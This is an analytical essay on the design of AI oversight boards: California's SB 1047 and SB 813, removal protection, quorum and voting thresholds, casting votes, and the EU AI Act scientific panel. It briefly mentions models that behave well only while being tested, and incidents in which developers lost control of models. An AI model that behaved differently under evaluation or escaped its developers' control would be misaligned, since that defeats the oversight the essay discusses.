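The expert seats matched the harms that the bill was meant to prevent: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure and models that commit serious crimes with little human oversight. In an earlier draft, from June 2024, the board had only five seats, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Governor would have chosen one member each from the open-source community, industry and academia, and the two legislative bodies would have chosen one each. None of the five needed expertise in weapons or cybersecurity. Under that draft, the board would also have directly supervised a Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited auditors and reviewed developers' certifications. By August the board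 had expert seats but no longer supervised the division, so its members would have been better able to judge the agency's proposals but less able to check the work behind them.

The secretary who heads the Government Operations Agency would have proposed the rules, and the board would have voted on them. The Governor appoints that secretary, would have appointed five of the board's nine members, and could have appointed its executive officer, who would have led its staff and run its administration.

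Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for no more than eight consecutive years. The bill also barred them from seeking or taking "instructions from another". The Governor could therefore have dismissed one of their own appointees for refusing instructions, even though the bill required that refusal. The Governor could not have dismissed the four legislative appointees. If those four opposed a rule, the Governor would have needed the votes of all five other members to pass it.

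### The seven seats of SB 813

Two years later, Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards that private auditors would use to assess AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out the bill's June text and the amendments McNerney accepted at the committee's hearing on 1 July.

| Seat | Who fills it, June text | Who fills it, after the July amendments |
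|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accounting | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor, who picks an accountant with experience of AI |
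| Attorney General | The Attorney General, or a designee | The Attorney General, or a designee |

The advocacy group Encode had asked for the change in appointments so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. The change achieved less than it seems to, because the Governor gave up two seats but gained the accountant's, and so still chose a majority, four of the seven members.

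Members would have served four-year terms and could have been reappointed. The text did not stagger the terms, so all the Governor's appointees could have come up for reappointment at once. It also had no rule on removal. In California, an official without a fixed term generally serves at the pleasure of whoever made the appointment, so the four-year term would probably have given these members more security than SB 1047 offered. They would still have had a reason to please the Governor as their terms neared their end.

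The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This is true, but a single official would have even less expertise. The committee's staff suggested that working groups could draft the standards for each field and the full commission could then vote on them, which would have brought in specialists without adding seats.

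### How the commission disappeared

SB 813 became law without the commission that earlier versions would have created. Under the January 2026 version, the commission would have designated "independent verification organizations", the most qualified tier of auditors, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June, the bill gave that power to a state agency, and the commission would only have written the criteria.

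McNerney removed the commission on 24 August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records author's amendments on that date, and a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), written the next day, confirms that they deleted the commission. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and Newsom signed it on 9 September. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), assigns the work to the Government Operations Agency. Some summaries, such as the one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still describe a commission, although the legal text on that page contains none.

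McNerney's announcement of the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as under the agency's direction but gives no reason for dropping the commission. Industry pressure may explain the change. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the deletion but continued to oppose the bill. Convenience may also explain it, since the committee's staff had already suggested building the commission more fully into an existing agency. The evidence for both explanations is circumstantial at best.

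The seven seats might have stayed empty even if the commission had survived. Under the June text, another body would have taken over the commission's work if a separate bill, AB 1709, created it. Newsom signed AB 1709 on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The law addresses addictive features on platforms used by children under 16, and the e-Safety Advisory Commission it sets up could have ended up writing standards for frontier models.

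The enacted law still involves outsiders by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Rival engineers are a sensible choice because each has a reason to expose the others' self-serving claims, although all of them may prefer weak rules. But working group members have no vote, and the agency may reject their advice.

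The agency's responsibilities grew on 18 September, nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, when he ordered it and the state's emergency services office to recommend further measures by 16 November, including outside safety evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the same order brought some of SB 813's deadlines forward by about a year. The agency, which has a single head, now has more duties than California had planned to give a seven-member commission.

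### What industry, labour and safety seats add

Someone who has recently worked at a frontier AI developer knows things that outsiders find hard to learn, such as how long a test really takes or which safeguards engineers tend to switch off. An industry member brings that knowledge to the board, but also brings the industry's interests. The two California bills handled this conflict differently. SB 1047 reserved a seat for industry but barred every member from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. A current OpenAI employee could not have served, and a former one would have had to sell any shares first. SB 813's business members were to represent companies that develop or deploy AI, and the proposed text had no similar bar.

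SB 1047's approach is better for a board that makes binding decisions, but it has gaps. The section on the board did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants could have served. It also did not impose a waiting period before a former member could take a job with a developer. A member who hopes for such a job has a conflict of interest that would not appear in a register of shareholdings.

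A few biased votes can make a board much less likely to reach the right decision. Suppose the seven members of a commission are each right 70% of the time, independently, and the right decision is to adopt a stricter standard. If all seven vote on the merits, they adopt it 87% of the time. If two business members always vote against it, four of the other five must vote in favour, which happens only 53% of the time. If those two abstain and the others decide by majority, the commission adopts the standard 84% of the time. The commission could therefore hear what the business members know and decide without them, with little loss of accuracy. This works only if the law requires a majority of those voting. If it required four votes however many members voted, abstaining would do as much harm as voting no.

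A labour seat can offset some of the bias. If the workers' member always votes for the stricter standard and the two business members always vote against it, the commission adopts it 65% of the time. There is a case for the seat even without this effect, because workers see how AI systems behave after deployment and may notice failures that never appear in a developer's test results. They also suffer harms that the other members might overlook. Their knowledge is less relevant to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so a labour seat suits SB 813's broad commission better than a board that deals only with catastrophic risks.

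Safety researchers have interests too, since many have built careers on the view that advanced AI is dangerous and some receive funding from people who share that view. This is a weaker conflict than owning shares in a company whose model is up for approval, because a researcher gains no money from a particular vote. A safety seat also ensures that at least one member has thought about how a model might behave well only while people are testing it. Without that seat, all five members of the board in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 could have been people who had never studied the question.

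### When one member is the designated expert

When a board seat is reserved for someone with particular expertise, the other members know whom to ask about that subject. This should help with hidden profiles, where groups overlook facts that only one member has. It also encourages the others to stop thinking for themselves once that member has spoken.

Members are right to defer to a biologist who judges questions about pathogens far better than they do. But an expert seat may cover fields its holder doesn't know well. SB 1047 reserved one seat for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and few people know all four fields well. A nuclear physicist in that seat might judge a question about viruses no better than the other members. If each of the nine members had a 55% chance of being right on that question, a board that deferred to the physicist would be right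 55% of the time, compared with 62% if all nine voted independently and the majority decided.

A second expert in the same field would help more than another generalist. A board that defers to one expert who is right 90% of the time will be wrong in 10% of cases. If two such experts judge independently, both will be wrong in 1% of cases, and they will disagree in 18%, which lets the other members see that the question is open. SB 1047 came close to this for AI, with two academics and a safety researcher, but had only one expert each for weapons and cybersecurity. A board could fill the gap by asking an outside specialist for a written opinion before the designated expert speaks.

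Deferring to the board's obvious expert is most troubling when that member also has a conflict of interest. This will often be true of the member in the industry seat when the board considers how developers train and test their models.

### Removal and Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has traditionally given members of federal commissions "for cause" removal protection. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it refused to allow the same protection for an agency's single director but left the older rule for commissions in place, which gave boards a legal advantage over single officers.

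*Trump v. Slaughter* put that advantage in doubt. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. On 22 September 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and, with three justices dissenting, let the dismissal stand until it ruled. That order did not itself overrule the 1935 decision, but a year later Sunstein thought it unlikely that Congress could still make his proposed AI commission independent.

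The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In another provisional order, in *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Court distinguished it from other agencies as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. A commission that wrote rules for AI companies and fined them would resemble the Federal Trade Commission much more than a central bank, so anyone designing a federal AI board should plan for a President who can dismiss its members at will.

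Staggered terms would do little to slow a new President who could remove members at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, so three terms would normally have to expire before a new President had appointed a majority. With the power to remove members at will, the President could dismiss every holdover on the first day. Replacing them would take longer because the Senate must confirm their successors, and the board might lack a quorum in the meantime.

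Rules on party balance would also become much weaker. No more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to the same party. This cap stops a President from appointing a fourth member of his own party, but it does not require him to appoint anyone from another party. After Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, only Republicans remained, which the cap allowed.

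The threat of dismissal can change votes even if the President never carries it out. Suppose the President wants a model released, the correct decision for a five-member board is to refuse, and each member judges correctly 70% of the time. If no member fears dismissal, a majority refuses 84% of the time. If two members always follow the President, the other three must all vote to refuse, which happens only 34% of the time. Members may also stop writing dissents, which would deprive Congress and the public of the best evidence that something went wrong.

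Supporters of presidential removal make the serious argument that voters cannot remove a commissioner, so a protected board could block a useful technology or approve a dangerous one for years with no elected official able to intervene. They can add that the threat of removal would rarely matter, because Presidents have no opinion on most technical questions. But it would matter when the President favours a particular developer or has promised a particular result, which is when independent votes are most valuable.

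Congress could not solve the problem by copying California and letting its own leaders appoint some members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not appoint officials who carry out federal law. Reserved seats would still help, because they restrict whom a President may appoint. A President who dismissed the board's weapons expert would have to nominate another weapons expert or leave the seat empty.

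### What states and private bodies can still do

The constitutional limits on protecting federal commissioners from dismissal do not apply to state officials. California's constitution gives the five members of the state's Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The Governor appoints them, but only the Legislature can dismiss them, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, by a two-thirds vote of each house. SB 1047 could have included similar protection but instead let each appointing authority dismiss its own members at will. A state board is still vulnerable because Congress can override the law it enforces. SB 1047 expressly did not apply where federal law pre-empted it.

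Companies have even more freedom, because a charter or trust agreement can set any terms and grounds for removal. No President appoints Anthropic's trustees, for example. How well such a document protects a private body's members depends on who can amend it.

SB 813 also gives private verifiers some protection against removal, which SB 1047's board members lacked. Before suspending or ending an organization's designation, the Government Operations Agency must consider listed grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The list does not clearly rule out other grounds, so the protection is weaker than a utilities commissioner's. Still, an auditor who reached an unwelcome conclusion could ask which listed ground applied.

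### Who chooses the chair

The President picks the chairs of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Trade Commission from among each commission's members. A new administration can therefore change an agency's direction quickly without dismissing anyone, and the public can see whose priorities the chair is pursuing. But the President can also take the post away, so a chair who wants to keep it must satisfy the White House before satisfying colleagues. If the President can also dismiss the other members, the whole board depends on the President for their seats.

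When members elect the chair, the chair needs their confidence. The members have also seen one another work, so they know better than a President filling a new post who listens and who knows the subject. The Federal Election Commission's members elect a chair for one year, and a member can hold the post only once per term of office. This keeps the chair from accumulating power, but a chair who changes every year may struggle to manage technical staff or defend a budget. Election can also be a formality. The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee elects its own chair, but by tradition it elects the President's choice to lead the Federal Reserve Board.

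Neither SB 1047 nor the proposed text of SB 813 specified who would chair its board. In SB 1047's case the omission may have mattered less than it appears, because an executive officer appointed by the Governor would have been the board's administrative head whoever the chair was. The members could have elected a chair they trusted and still depended on that officer for their briefings. Letting members choose the chair protects their judgment only if that chair or the full board also controls the staff.

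## Quorum and voting rules

A board with an expert for every kind of risk can still make decisions without most of them. Under the rules many American boards follow, three members of a nine-member board can adopt a decision, as can two of a five-member board. A law can require more votes, but this makes it easier for a few absent or stubborn members to block decisions.

### How few members can decide

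Suppose that a board has a quorum of Q members and adopts a motion if a majority of those present vote for it. When only Q members attend, the fewest votes that can carry the motion are

$$D=\left\lfloor \frac{Q}{2}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the half-brackets mean that Q/2 rounds down to a whole number. If the quorum is a bare majority of the seats, D is well below half of the board.

| Members | Quorum | Fewest votes that can adopt a decision |
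|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 31 | 16 |

If a five-member board has a quorum of three and decides by a majority of those present, two members who would lose 3–2 with everyone voting can win 2–1 when only one of their opponents attends. If three of the five members attend at random, both of the two will be present 30% of the time. A chair who sets the meeting dates can make this outcome more likely by choosing a date when their opponents are unavailable.

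A higher quorum reduces this risk, but a board that needed every member present couldn't act when one was ill. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that one member could also block the board deliberately by staying away. This can happen with an ordinary quorum too. Suppose three of five members attend and two of them favour a motion. The motion passes if the third votes against it, but can't pass if she walks out, because the board then has no quorum. A law can remove this incentive to leave by requiring a fixed number of votes to pass a motion, such as three of five, however many members attend, so that leaving has the same effect as voting no.

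*Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) compared 76 federal commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes. Such commissions have written their own, usually so they can keep working when seats are empty. Sunstein's proposal for an AI commission also doesn't specify a quorum or voting threshold. If Congress left them out too, two of his five commissioners could make binding rules for the whole industry.

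### What the courts have allowed

The leading case on small majorities is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967). All five members of the Federal Trade Commission heard arguments about whether a company had made illegal payments and promotional allowances. Two then left, and a new member who had missed the hearing declined to take part. The remaining three agreed that the allowances were illegal but split 2–1 on the payments. An appeals court refused to enforce the order against the payments, holding that two votes on a five-member commission were not enough.

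The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Under the common law, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of the quorum can act for the whole body, unless a statute provides otherwise. The appeals court had doubted that Congress would create a politically balanced commission of five and let two members act for it. The justices replied that almost all federal commissions have several members, long terms and a balance of parties, yet Congress has given them different voting rules. It let a majority of a quorum act for the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but required a unanimous quorum at the Federal Maritime Commission. If an AI board is meant to need three votes out of five, the law therefore has to state that number, because a court will not infer it from the number of seats.

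When the FTC decided *Flotill*, its rules required three members for a quorum, so the two members who wanted to condemn the payments could not have done so if the dissenter had not attended.

The Court was stricter in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010). The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and a quorum of three, but its statute lets it delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, two of whom make a quorum of the group. At the end of 2007 the board had four members and was about to lose two. It delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom left within days, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases. The Court held by five votes to four that they had no authority to decide them, because the group had to keep three members. The dissenters thought that the statute allowed the arrangement and that the board had acted sensibly to avoid shutting down.

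The two cases are consistent. Two votes can be enough when a third member takes part and is outvoted, but under the labour board's statute two members could not carry on alone after the third seat in their group became vacant. An outvoted member still matters because she can raise objections and write a dissent.

A board can weaken this protection by changing how it calculates its quorum. The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions* notes that the law is unsettled on whether vacant seats count towards the majority that makes a quorum. Corporate law counts them. In 2005 the FTC stopped counting them and defined its quorum as a majority of the members in office. This led the law firm Kelley Drye to ask, in *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* (2018), whether the commission could act by a vote of 1–0. On a five-seat board with this rule, adopting a decision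 still takes at least two votes while two or more members remain. Once only one is left, that member can decide alone, even though no one voted to turn the board into a single-headed agency.

### The boards that lost their quorum in 2025

The FTC's quorum rule let it keep working after President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025. Many other boards had to stop making formal decisions that year. Bednar and Phillips name six that lost their quorums within six months of Trump's inauguration, often because he had dismissed members.

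| Board | Members needed to act | How it fell short in 2025 | What could still go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 3 of 5 | Dismissals | Staff investigated complaints and filed some lawsuits, but the commission could not change its formal guidance |
| National Labor Relations Board | 3 of 5 | Dismissal | Regional offices ran union elections and judges heard cases, but the board could not decide appeals |
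| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | Dismissal and retirement | Administrative judges issued first decisions, but the board could not review them |
| Federal Election Commission | 4 of 6 | Dismissal and departures | Staff published campaign finance reports, but the commission could not open investigations or impose fines |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 5 of 9 | Dismissals | Managers ran the power system, but the directors could not approve major new plans |
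| Federal Communications Commission | 3 of 5 | Resignations | Staff handled routine matters for the short time until a new member arrived |

In each case the staff kept working under powers they already had, but decisions that needed the members' votes had to wait. An AI board in this position could probably go on testing models and collecting incident reports, but it could not change its rules when a new danger appeared.

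A missing quorum can delay decisions for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, also lacked a quorum for five years, from 2017 to 2022, because the Senate was slow to confirm new members. Bednar and Phillips report that when employees tried to go straight to court, a federal appeals court refused to let them skip the board and called the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance". A developer waiting for permission to release a model, or a citizen waiting for a ruling against one, would have good reason to fear the same answer.

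Congress can help keep a board working by letting members stay after their terms end until they are replaced. This helps when confirmations are slow but not when members are dismissed, and members can still choose to leave, as one retiring member of the Merit Systems Protection Board did although the statute would have allowed another year. Congress can also lower the quorum temporarily. If vacancies leave the Consumer Product Safety Commission with only two members, those two make a quorum for six months, a rule the commission relied on in 2025. Six months is a sensible limit because it gives the President and Senate time to fill a seat without letting them put it off indefinitely.

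Bednar and Phillips argue that a President might violate the Constitution by dismissing board members if the loss of a quorum then stops the executive branch from carrying out the law. Designing an AI board that depends on courts accepting this argument would be unwise. A President who wants a board to stop working can dismiss members and nominate no replacements, so the law's drafters mainly need to decide what should happen to AI models while the board lacks a quorum.

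### How many votes to require

A board that decides whether to approve models can err by approving an unsafe model or rejecting a safe one. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in the 1980s, using committees that choose among good and bad projects. Requiring more votes for approval lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones, so the right number of votes depends on how serious each mistake is.

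Suppose that each of five members approves an unsafe model 30% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, independently.

| Votes needed for approval | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.2% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32.8% |

With a threshold of three, the board does better than any single member on both counts. A threshold of four makes the board much safer, but it rejects about a quarter of safe models. If the board must be unanimous, it rejects two thirds of them.

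Now suppose that one model in twenty is unsafe. Raising the threshold from three votes to four keeps about 0.7 more unsafe models off the market for every 100 models reviewed, and blocks about 19 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is at least 29 times as bad as blocking a safe one. By the same calculation, requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is at least 275 times as bad. Most unsafe models will not cause a catastrophe, which some people would say is easily that bad. Blocking a safe model may only mean a few months' delay while the developer runs more tests. A board could require three votes for ordinary updates and four for models with new and dangerous abilities.

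Requiring more votes to approve a release is most useful when members tend to miss the same kind of danger for unrelated reasons. In an earlier example, each of five members recognised only 40% of dangerous models, and a majority vote caught just 32%. If any two members could stop a release, the board would catch 66% of dangerous models and wrongly stop about 2% of safe ones. If any one member could stop a release, it would catch 92% but also stop 23% of safe models.

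These figures assume that members judge independently. Suppose instead that they do so in only half of all cases, and that in the other half all five follow the same test report, which leads them to approve 30% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. Moving from three votes to unanimity then lowers the share of unsafe models approved only from 23% to 15%, because a misleading report misleads all five members. The share of safe models approved still falls from 87% to 56%. Better tests therefore improve decisions more than stricter voting does when members share their evidence.

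Unanimity can also change how people vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998, in a model of juries, that requiring unanimity can lead to more wrongful convictions, because each juror votes as if her vote will decide the verdict. A member of an AI board might reason the same way. If approval must be unanimous, her vote changes the outcome only when the other four have approved. If those four voted on their own evidence, their approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 51, while her own doubts divide the odds by only 3.5. She should therefore approve the model despite her doubts, unless she thinks releasing an unsafe model is at least 275 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If several members reason like this, their votes no longer reflect their own evidence, and unanimity protects the public less than the table suggests.

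### What happens when the board does not decide

The law also has to settle what a developer may do if the board doesn't act. Suppose one law forbids a release unless three of five members approve it, and another allows a release unless three of five vote to block it. The two laws produce the same results when all five members vote, with the same error rates as before, but very different results when some members are missing or abstain.

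| Members voting | Three votes needed to approve: unsafe / safe models released | Three votes needed to block: unsafe / safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% / 94.2% | 16.3% / 94.2% |
| 4 | 8.4% / 81.9% | 34.8% / 97.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% / 51.2% | 65.7% / 99.2% |
| 2 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

If the board must vote to approve a release, each vacancy makes it more cautious, and with only two members left it can't approve any model. Vacancies help developers if the board must instead vote to block a release. One empty seat then more than doubles the share of unsafe models released, and a board of two can't block any. A President could free developers from such a board by dismissing three members, without changing the law or winning any member's vote.

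Under a rule like the one in the American AI Security Act, a model can be released if the board doesn't finish its review by a deadline, so anyone who can delay the review long enough can secure the release. Congress could pause the deadline whenever the board lacks a quorum. That would protect the public, but a President could then hold up a disfavoured company's model by leaving board seats empty. A reasonable compromise would be to pause the deadline only for models above a stated level of danger and let the others go ahead.

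Abstentions have the same effect as vacancies. If blocking a release takes three votes, a member who rightly abstains because she owns shares in the developer still helps the developer, because one fewer member can vote to block. The law could let a substitute vote in her place, or reduce the number of votes needed when a member has a conflict of interest.

### Casting votes

Vacancies and abstentions also create ties, which many boards let the chair break. Some chairs vote only when the other members tie, while others vote as ordinary members and vote again if there is a tie. This second vote can greatly increase the chair's power.

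The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power by how often each member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every group of members that could win a vote and counts, for each member, the groups that would lose without her. Her power is her count divided by the total of all members' counts.

Take a board with a chair and three other members, A, B and C, on which the chair's side wins a tie.

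- The chair and one other member can win together. There are three such pairs, and both members of each pair are decisive.
- The chair and two others can also win. There are three such groups, and only the chair is decisive, because the chair and either one of the others would still win.
- A, B and C can win together against the chair, and all three are decisive.
- If all four agree, nobody is decisive.

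The chair is decisive in six cases and each of the other three members in two. Of these twelve, the chair's six amount to half of the voting power, and each other member's two amount to a sixth. Without a casting vote, each of the four would have a quarter.

On a five-member board where everyone votes, ties can't occur, and each member has a fifth of the voting power. On a six-member board, a casting vote gives the chair a third. If an ordinary member leaves the five-member board, a casting vote raises the chair's share to a half. If the President dismissed that member, the same President may also have picked the chair. A casting vote that seems harmless on a full five-member board can therefore change who controls the board after a single dismissal.

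The casting vote lets a board settle ties but does not make its decisions more accurate. If four equally able members judge independently and split 2–2, each side is equally likely to be right, so following the chair is no more reliable than tossing a coin. For four members with the error rates used above, letting the chair break ties in favour of release raises the share of unsafe models approved from 8.4% to 21.6%, and the share of safe models approved from 81.9% to 89.6%. This may be a good trade for minor updates, but it is a poor one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

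The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although real members have allies and settled opinions. It also leaves out agenda control and persuasion, so it may understate the power of a chair whose colleagues tend to follow the chair's lead. It is most useful for comparing two sets of rules before anyone knows who will sit on the board.

A board can keep the chair's casting vote but remove most of the chair's discretion over how to use it. In the British House of Commons, the Speaker votes only to break ties and by convention votes for further debate, or against a change if no further debate is possible. An AI board could require its chair to break ties in favour of more testing. The board would then always reach a decision, but the chair could not use a tie to release a model that half the members thought unsafe.

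### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

Congress gave the Federal Election Commission six members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, and required four votes to open an investigation, issue a rule or impose a penalty. A party therefore needs the vote of at least one member from outside the party to use the commission against its opponents, but the commission also cannot take any of these steps when the parties disagree.

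How members group together can matter more than how many favour an investigation. Suppose a six-member commission needs four votes to investigate, and each member would vote to investigate a real violation 70% of the time. If the members judge independently, at least four will vote to investigate 74% of the time. If they instead form two blocs of three, each voting as a unit and independently of the other, the commission will investigate only when both blocs favour it, which happens 49% of the time. An AI board could divide in the same way without any rule about parties, if half of its members generally trusted the developers and the other half didn't.

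A tie at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) usually helps the person accused, because the commission needs the votes of four of its six members to act. If it dismisses a complaint after a tie, the person who complained can sue, but courts have treated the reasons given by the members who voted against proceeding as the commission's own. Three members can therefore block a case and provide the official reasons for dismissing it. People often cite the FEC as a warning against even-numbered boards, but for an AI regulator the effect of a deadlock would depend on what happens by default when the board doesn't act.

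Giving the chair a casting vote would end the FEC's ties, but the chair changes every year, so one party could control enforcement during an election and lose that control a year later. A seventh member would have similar drawbacks if a President could appoint a loyal supporter. Congress evidently preferred inaction to one-sided enforcement. That choice is easier to defend for campaign finance, where police and prosecutors can still pursue serious crimes, than for a dangerous AI model that no other agency has the power to stop.

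### Voting rules for boards inside companies

Companies can write their own voting rules, within limits such as Delaware's law on company boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices for a company that wants a board to reduce the risks from its AI systems. If the board has ten members and the company requires a majority of all of them, a decision takes six votes. If the company requires a majority of those present and seven attend, four votes are enough. A company may also require a larger majority for some decisions, limit votes on a subject to the members of a committee, or give outside experts a temporary vote, which would help if a question about pathogens came up while the board's only biologist was away.

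Quadratic voting lets people express how strongly they feel as well as which side they favour. On an AI board, this could help a lone member who has seen a serious danger that the others think unlikely. It would also help a member who was confident and wrong, so it seems better suited to choosing which risks to study than to approving a release.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, is one example of how a company's oversight board can vote. Under its 2023 rules, decisions required a majority of the members present, nobody could vote by proxy, and members could not abstain when deliberating on a case. The ban on proxies meant members had to take part in a meeting before they voted. The ban on abstention stopped them from avoiding unpopular decisions, though it could also have forced them to vote on questions they didn't understand.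 The board had to give at least eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person but only two days' notice of a remote one, or less in an imminent emergency. Eight weeks would be much too long for an urgent decision about an AI model.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold or quorum could bias a board towards inaction, and that a board can't respond to emergencies if it can't call extra meetings or can do so only at the company's request. A high threshold is a precaution when the board must approve each release, but it is dangerous when the board can only veto releases, because the company can go ahead if the board doesn't act. Companies should let a small number of members call a meeting and delay a release until then, even if a final veto requires a majority.

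### The European Union's scientific panel

The scientific panel created by the EU's AI Act has several voting thresholds. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a full panel of 60 on 1 June 2026.

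The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk in the EU. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), an alert lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model and request measures from its developer. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The panel can't order anything itself. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert and may close it without taking measures.

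Different actions need different levels of support from a panel of 60.

| Action | Support needed | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the chair to arrange a public hearing | Three members | 3 |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a developer | One third of all members, through the member leading the task | 20 |
| Issue a qualified alert | Simple majority of all members | 31 |

It makes sense to require less support for a question than for an accusation. The regulation sets no quorum, and an alert doesn't need one, because it requires a majority of all the members, not only of those who vote. If 40 respond, 31 of them must agree, which is more than three quarters. If only 31 respond, they must be unanimous. If the rule required only a majority of a 31-member quorum, 16 votes would be enough. The regulation gives the chair no casting vote, and 30 votes are not enough for an alert.

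The majority rule for alerts may be too strict. The Commission justifies it by saying that an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. But the AI Office would spend at most two weeks reviewing an unnecessary alert, and the developer would face some trouble, whereas a missed alert could leave a dangerous model in use. Some risks will also be obvious only to specialists. Suppose that each of the 60 members has a 45% chance of recognising a real danger, independently. At least 31 would do so only about 18% of the time, while at least 20 would do so about 97% of the time. Letting one third of the panel issue an alert would therefore catch many more real dangers, and the AI Office could still dismiss false alarms. However, officials might pay less attention to alerts if they came often and from a minority. The panel could reduce this problem by publishing how many members supported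 each alert.

The panel sets its own rules of procedure by a majority of its members, but it needs the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, therefore has a say in how the panel votes. The rules must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless enough members object before a deadline. A member who hasn't read the proposal can therefore count as a supporter. This is convenient for approving minutes, but it would be a bad way to issue an alert, since nobody could tell how many experts had examined the evidence.

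The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission, and met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Without needing 31 votes, they later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's first in-person meeting on 23 November, but does not mention any alert. So far, the panel's visible influence has come from helping officials ask better questions.

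## How decisions pass from the board to its chair

A rule that three of five members must approve a release applies only to decisions that members vote on. Someone must also hire the testers, decide which model they examine first and summarise their findings. On most American commissions, the chair controls that work. Who can take such powers back depends on how the chair got them. A chair can get them from a statute or a board vote, or can accumulate them without anyone granting them, because seats are empty or colleagues have stopped objecting.

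### What Congress gave to chairs in 1950

The first independent federal regulatory commission had a very weak chair. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, and its five members chose their own chair, whose only extra power was to approve expenses, according to Todd Phillips (2024) in *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions*. Each member later supervised one or more of the commission's thirteen bureaus and decided which of those bureaus' cases to send to colleagues.

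By the 1940s, commissions run this way looked wasteful. Congress had asked a commission under former President Herbert Hoover to study how the government was organised, and one of its committees examined nine regulatory commissions. It found members spending their time on minor promotions, routine letters and requests to file documents late, while bureau chiefs reported to "five or more masters". The committee wanted the chair to take charge of administration, with the full commission keeping the final say on major matters.

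In 1950, President Truman sent Congress plans along these lines, each of which would take effect unless Congress rejected it. *Reorganization Plan No. 10 of 1950* divided the work of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, as follows:

| The chair received | The commission kept |
|---|---|
| Appointing and supervising staff | Approving the heads of major units; commissioners' own office staff |
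| Distributing work among staff and units | General policies and regulatory decisions, which the chair must follow |
| Spending the commission's money | Revising budget estimates and dividing funds among major programmes |

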